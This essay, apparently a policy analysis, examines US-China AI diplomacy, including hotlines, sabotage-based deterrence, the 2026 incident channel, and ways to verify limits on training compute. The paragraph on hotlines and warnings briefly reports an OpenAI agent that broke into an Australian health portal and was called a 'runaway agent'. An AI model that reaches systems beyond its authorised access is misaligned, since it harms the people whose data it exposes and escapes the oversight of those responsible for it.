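A leader can also try to give its rivals more to gain by cooperating than by fighting or racing. Drexler returned to this problem in "Coercive Cooperation", a May 2025 essay on his website AI Prospects that looks for ways to make cooperation the better choice for both sides. Pressure alone cannot do that. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat to shoot someone if he takes another step works only if he believes you won't shoot if he stops. Likewise, China has a reason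 to accept limits under pressure only if accepting them leaves it safer than refusing.

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that if technology made everyone enormously richer, countries would have little reason to risk that wealth by fighting for a larger share.

For example, suppose two countries each have half the world's wealth, AI multiplies the total by 1,000, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to a government. If the countries share the gains equally, each gets about 10 doublings. A country that seized everything would get about 11. If failure would leave that country no richer than today, trying would make sense only if its chance of success were more than 91%. Without the growth, seizing everything would bring one doubling instead of none, and a country that tried and failed would be no worse off than before.

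The argument works for wealth, but less well for security, which depends on how a country compares with its rivals. A government that is 1,000 times richer can still fear a neighbour that could disarm it. The leader would also have to persuade its rivals that they would get their half.

Amodei offers countries a share of AI's benefits if they support the entente, and Forethought's plan adds equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Recent history gives governments reason to doubt such promises:

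- Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.
- Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Eight years later NATO bombed its forces during an uprising, and rebels killed its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.
- Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

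These cases differ, since Ukraine never had full control of the weapons and NATO intervened in Libya because Gaddafi threatened to crush the uprising. But in each case, a country gave something up early and then depended for years on other governments to keep their side of the bargain.

Benefits are therefore most reassuring when the rival can keep them. The leader can cut off access to an AI model in an afternoon, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026, but it cannot take back the recipe for a new medicine, or easily recover a data centre in another country. Some lasting benefits, such as advanced chips, would also help the rival to catch up. Medicines, clean energy designs and safety research mostly avoid this problem, though they don't protect the rival from attack.

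### Hotlines and warnings

Hotlines require much less of both sides. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American planes flying towards the fighting were going to help the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked by mistake.

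A hotline helps only if the other side answers it. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for an "AI red phone" between the two countries but acknowledges that such lines have a mixed history. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing may have thought that being easy to reach would encourage American flights near its coast, or it may have refused to answer as a protest.

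Governments also have to agree on what they will report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile tests. Even a clear rule can fail if a warning isn't passed on to the people who need it. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the Russian radar crews never received the warning. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, the first time this is publicly known to have happened.

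AI creates a new use for such warnings. If the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal in June 2026 had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Beijing might have blamed American intelligence. A quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Australian breach, and a government cannot warn others about a breach it doesn't know about. China might also have suspected that the story of a runaway agent was a cover for a deliberate attack.

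The leader can make such explanations more believable by being open about its own accidents. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials give their Chinese counterparts a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from an American company more than one from its own. Candour about accidents would address that fear, but it would do less to reassure Beijing about AI that works as Washington intends.

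### Reassurance by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way around the commitment problem. If each power can sabotage the other's bid for dominance, neither has to believe the other's promises. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

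The threats range from cyberattacks, through open attacks on the power stations and cooling systems that a data centre depends on, to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already close to this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

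The leader can reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable to them instead of building a defensive shield. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar logic in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences. A government that buried its data centres or spread them across many sites could look as if it was preparing to pull far ahead. But it would also have good reasons to protect them from thieves and terrorists, and rivals could not easily tell which motive mattered most.

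Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that the plan has an "observability problem". A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but the start of a dangerous AI project might be a new algorithm inside a building that looks the same as before. Rivals could fail to see it, or sabotage an ordinary project by mistake. If an intelligence agency reviews a rival's programme four times a year, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly concluding that a bid for dominance has begun, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

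David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, accepts much of the plan but thinks its trigger comes too late. By the time AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, rivals might have too little time to notice, decide and act. If they act earlier, they will have weaker evidence and be more likely to be wrong. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, while sabotage has to happen before the AI has done any harm.

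Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about information, since a leader might hold back if it saw a fair chance that its rivals would discover and wreck its project. But a leader that expects to win quickly might take that chance. The plan also depends on both sides limiting their sabotage, which would be hard without a hotline and some shared idea of what counts as a bid for dominance.

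### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented it as a set of practical deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

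Neither side came to the September talks ready to slow down. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, said, "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not. In a post that many people read as Beijing's conditions for the talks, China's state broadcaster called on the United States to separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition, and to investigate and audit its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress points out that the United States was already partly meeting the second condition, since state officials were investigating OpenAI and Illinois had passed a law requiring audits. Each government could therefore name something the other should do first, much as the American and Soviet governments did in 1946.

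The first session took place that month as part of a round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' written accounts of that visit largely agree on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's fact sheet describes the same two steps. The accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it artificial intelligence.

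Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is much vaguer in these respects than the nuclear agreement of 1971.

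The two armed forces already have other ways to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss avoiding misunderstandings, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI system caused a collision at sea, these contacts could matter more than the AI channel, because the officers involved would already know one another.

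In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help both countries avoid accidents without revealing how to build a model. But neither government appears to have published an account of a separate working session in November, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this agenda officials covered.

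Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation, but its account does not describe any specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

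The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces.

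A written version of the agreement would be more useful because the important words are vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would need to decide which operations are major and how much a human has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is "involved", but he may just approve whatever appears on the screen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions belong to people. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when both governments said in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

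Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change for a president who had resisted new rules. But at the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted there, concluded that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

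American actions that week support his reading. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the presidents met. The Institute for Progress had estimated that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also defended the restrictions and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

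For China, the year's agreements offer some reassurance that the United States does not want a war caused by an accident or a machine error. Both countries would lose from such a war, so each can believe the other on this point without much trust. The agreements give China almost no assurance that the United States would stop short of a decisive advantage, or about what it would do with one. They also require Washington to give up very little. Gorbachev's troop withdrawals were persuasive partly because they weakened his own army, whereas even a government that planned to dominate its rivals could want a hotline to prevent accidents.

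China has so far kept the dispute over chips from ending the talks. On 24 November it extended its suspension of limits on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, metals that go into chips and military equipment. A researcher at its commerce ministry told reporters that Beijing was being patient but had many ways to respond, depending on how much the new rules hurt Chinese companies. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

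## Could rivals check that an agreement to limit AI is being kept?

Drexler expected a worldwide ban on dangerous AI to fail because negotiators would find no natural line between dangerous work and ordinary computing, and because a government could easily hide software. Both points still hold for software. But companies now train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can produce and which together use as much electricity as a town.

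An agreement could limit the computing used to train a model without having to define which software is dangerous. The limit would be arbitrary, but inspectors could measure the computing used. The United States and the Soviet Union set a similar limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### How large would a secret project have to be?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do up to 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. If a training run achieves about 40% of that, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.3 × 10²² a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the size at which California's main duties begin, would take about 40,000 chip-years. A developer could finish it in six months with 80,000 chips.

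Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same result would take a 27th of the computing after three years, or about 1,500 chip-years.

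The table below assumes that each chip needs about one kilowatt, the figure used in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to find hidden chips.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-years | Chips to finish in six months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 80,000 | 80 MW |
| The same result after three years of better methods | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3 MW |
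| The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 800 | 1,600 | 1.6 MW |
| The limit Scher and colleagues propose | 10²⁴ | 80 | 160 | 0.16 MW |

Inspectors looking for the largest training run would have a short list of places to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, which they thought was probably an undercount. A 3 MW site would be much harder to pick out. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock.

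The largest training runs keep growing. Belfield thought in 2024 that by 2030 a developer could attempt a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would need about 5,000 MW. The biggest projects may therefore become easier to detect, even as it becomes easier to hide a project to match today's best models. An agreement that covered only the biggest projects would be fairly easy to check, but after a few years those checks could miss a country secretly building the kind of system that had led governments to sign it.

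These estimates depend on methods continuing to improve at the same rate and on cheats learning about the improvements. Newer chips also do more computation per unit of electricity, so a hidden site could be smaller than the table suggests.

### Ways to check

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal check would show each side that the other is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets.

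Chips are a good place to start checking because few companies make them. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every advanced chip would have a number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check where the chips were. Only countries that accepted inspections could import the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres.

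This should work better for new chips than for those already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Investigators could look for some of these chips by following purchases. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that borrows the idea from anti-money-laundering work, mentions a tool that people in Ukraine built to estimate the country's computing capacity from public procurement records.

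Researchers already use satellites to watch large data centres. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found that the two did not always match.

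Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so inspectors inside would need to tell whether a company was training a new model or just running an old one for customers. One method is to allow only slow cables between groups of chips. Because chips exchange much more data during training, the company could still serve its customers but could not train a large model. Inspectors could also ask for a list of the jobs the chips had done and rerun some to see whether the list was true.

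Devices built into the chips could eventually do some of this checking. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop devices secure enough to resist a capable government that feared being caught. Scher and colleagues had seen little progress by late 2025, so they would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off until the devices were ready.

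People are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of them and watch for groups that suddenly stop publishing or change jobs. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods need no new technology, but they do depend on people willing to take a serious risk.

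Scher and colleagues rate how much each method would help one country check another. This table gives the smallest group of chips, in H100 equivalents, for which they consider each method very useful.

| Method | Smallest group of chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | 10,000 | Researchers already use satellite images |
| Inspections | 100 | Nuclear inspectors have long experience, but no treaty lets them into data centres |
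| Sales records | 16 | Companies have records, but there is no international registry |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Governments could start now, but need people to come forward |
| Tracking through software updates to existing chips | None | Owners could refuse the updates |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combined methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. If three independent methods each missed half of all secret sites, only one site in eight would escape all three. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because an underground site with its own power supply could evade both satellites and checks on the electricity grid.

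### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. They hope almost every country will join. At first, the United States and China would make up the Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed.

The main limits are these:

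- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may use only approved methods and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must put them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

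A cluster of 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations under Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions, or about five years at the speed assumed earlier. But after seven years of improvement in training methods at the rate they cite, the same cluster could match the result of today's 5 × 10²⁶-operation run in about 14 months. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medicine and self-driving cars.

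If a member suspected cheating, it could ask for an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Baruch fought to remove a similar veto in 1946. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its spies and satellites, but it could not inspect the site.

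The treaty therefore relies heavily on the threat of force. A member with credible evidence of a violation should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort it could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against justified attacks, but a nuclear power might well break that promise if a rival bombed it. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. It could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

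Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would have major drawbacks. People would miss out on the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues also say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They suggest building up to it with joint declarations, better communication and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026 would be a small step in that direction.

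Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, is less demanding. The agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes, set safety rules and begin inspecting data centres. Frontier training could continue under those rules. Governments would find this much easier to accept, but it would not satisfy people who think nobody yet knows how to train a superintelligence safely.

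### When would governments want to stop?

Even perfect inspections would not stop governments that preferred to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to study when two self-interested governments would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Unlike the earlier racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, theirs allows a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's victory.

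Each government either pauses, which removes the risk of losing control, or races, which gives it a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to a government, and in the harshest version of the model a rival's safe win is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both, so *C* measures how bad they think it would be. If the two are equally capable, each has a 50% chance of winning when both pause or both race. If only one races, it has an 82% chance of winning, assuming fairly low uncertainty about how capability affects the race.

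From their formulas, three outcomes follow for equal rivals:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, each government must judge whether the other is really pausing. Roussel and colleagues do not model inspections, but their formulas can show how much confidence inspections would need to provide. The payoffs below are for one of two equal rivals.

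| How bad a catastrophe is | Both pause | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 79% |
| *C* = 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | 20% |

When *C* is 2, racing alone is almost as good as a joint pause, so a government should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is doing the same. When *C* is 5, racing alone is hardly worth the risk, so being 20% sure is enough. Governments that are very afraid of losing control could therefore accept quite weak inspections, but those that are only moderately afraid would need good ones.

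A joint pause also becomes easier if losing to a rival is less bad or the result of the race is less certain. If a rival's safe win were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for a joint pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty would lower it by about as much.

A large lead makes agreement harder. If the leader had an 88% chance of winning when both made the same choice, it would pause at a *C* of 1.4 whatever its rival did. The rival would not join the pause until *C* reached 3.6, because it could use the leader's pause to overtake. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that the United States has the best chance of productive talks when it is far ahead.

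Roussel and colleagues think growing fear of AI is moving governments towards the conditions for a moratorium. They cite polls, warnings from researchers, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in September 2026 his treasury secretary was still saying the United States could not pause. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

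The model may also make a pause look more attractive than it is. It assumes that if both governments pause, one of them still wins safely in the end, so pausing together is worth 0.5 to each. If the pause lasted for decades, that prize would come so late that leaders who care mainly about the next election might give it little weight.

### Could a country hide its chips?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres or other well-hidden sites with good security. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model. Intercepting internet traffic would not help much either, because most of the data in a training run stays inside the building.

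The draft treaty allows at most 20 special inspections in each country each year. If a country had 1,000 possible sites and was cheating at one of them, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 2% chance of finding it. They would need a tip from a spy, a supplier or a whistleblower to know where to look.

A country could also spread a training run over many small sites. Splitting 50,000 chips into groups of 16 would take 3,125 sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. This is persuasive if the chips are in thousands of ordinary buildings, since so many people would have to help, but less so if they are on a few military bases, because the draft treaty allows foreign inspectors' access to be more limited at sensitive sites.

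Even if inspectors found every chip, a country could stop cooperating and start using the chips it had declared. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in less than five months. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other governments much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under guard. They suggest that nervous governments could move the chips to other countries or add switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

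### What would democracies give up?

According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Scher and colleagues share this concern and think a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They therefore want a treaty that binds both countries.

A joint halt would still change the balance between the United States and China. American companies could keep running their existing models, and at first they would have many more chips for this than Chinese companies. But the treaty would normally let members sell each other chips, so China could buy those that Washington now withholds. If the treaty later collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position. The treaty would also give China, an autocracy, an equal say over the world's most important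 technology, which Drexler wanted democracies to control.

The other worry is that enforcing an agreement could reduce freedom at home. Governments would track AI researchers' jobs, interview them and punish banned research, perhaps severely. They would also have to stop people from publishing or teaching it. Scher and colleagues reply that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, and that narrowly defined powers, transparency and controls shared between countries would make abuse less likely. They think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, one to ten people might hold unmatched power.

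Their reply depends on how likely such a breakthrough is. The surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, while the concentration of power might never happen. A ban on publishing would also make it harder for outside scientists and journalists to judge whether officials were setting the right limits, as *The Progressive* found when it tried to write about the hydrogen bomb. The draft treaty would protect people who report violations to the treaty's technical body or a member government, but not people who take them to a newspaper.
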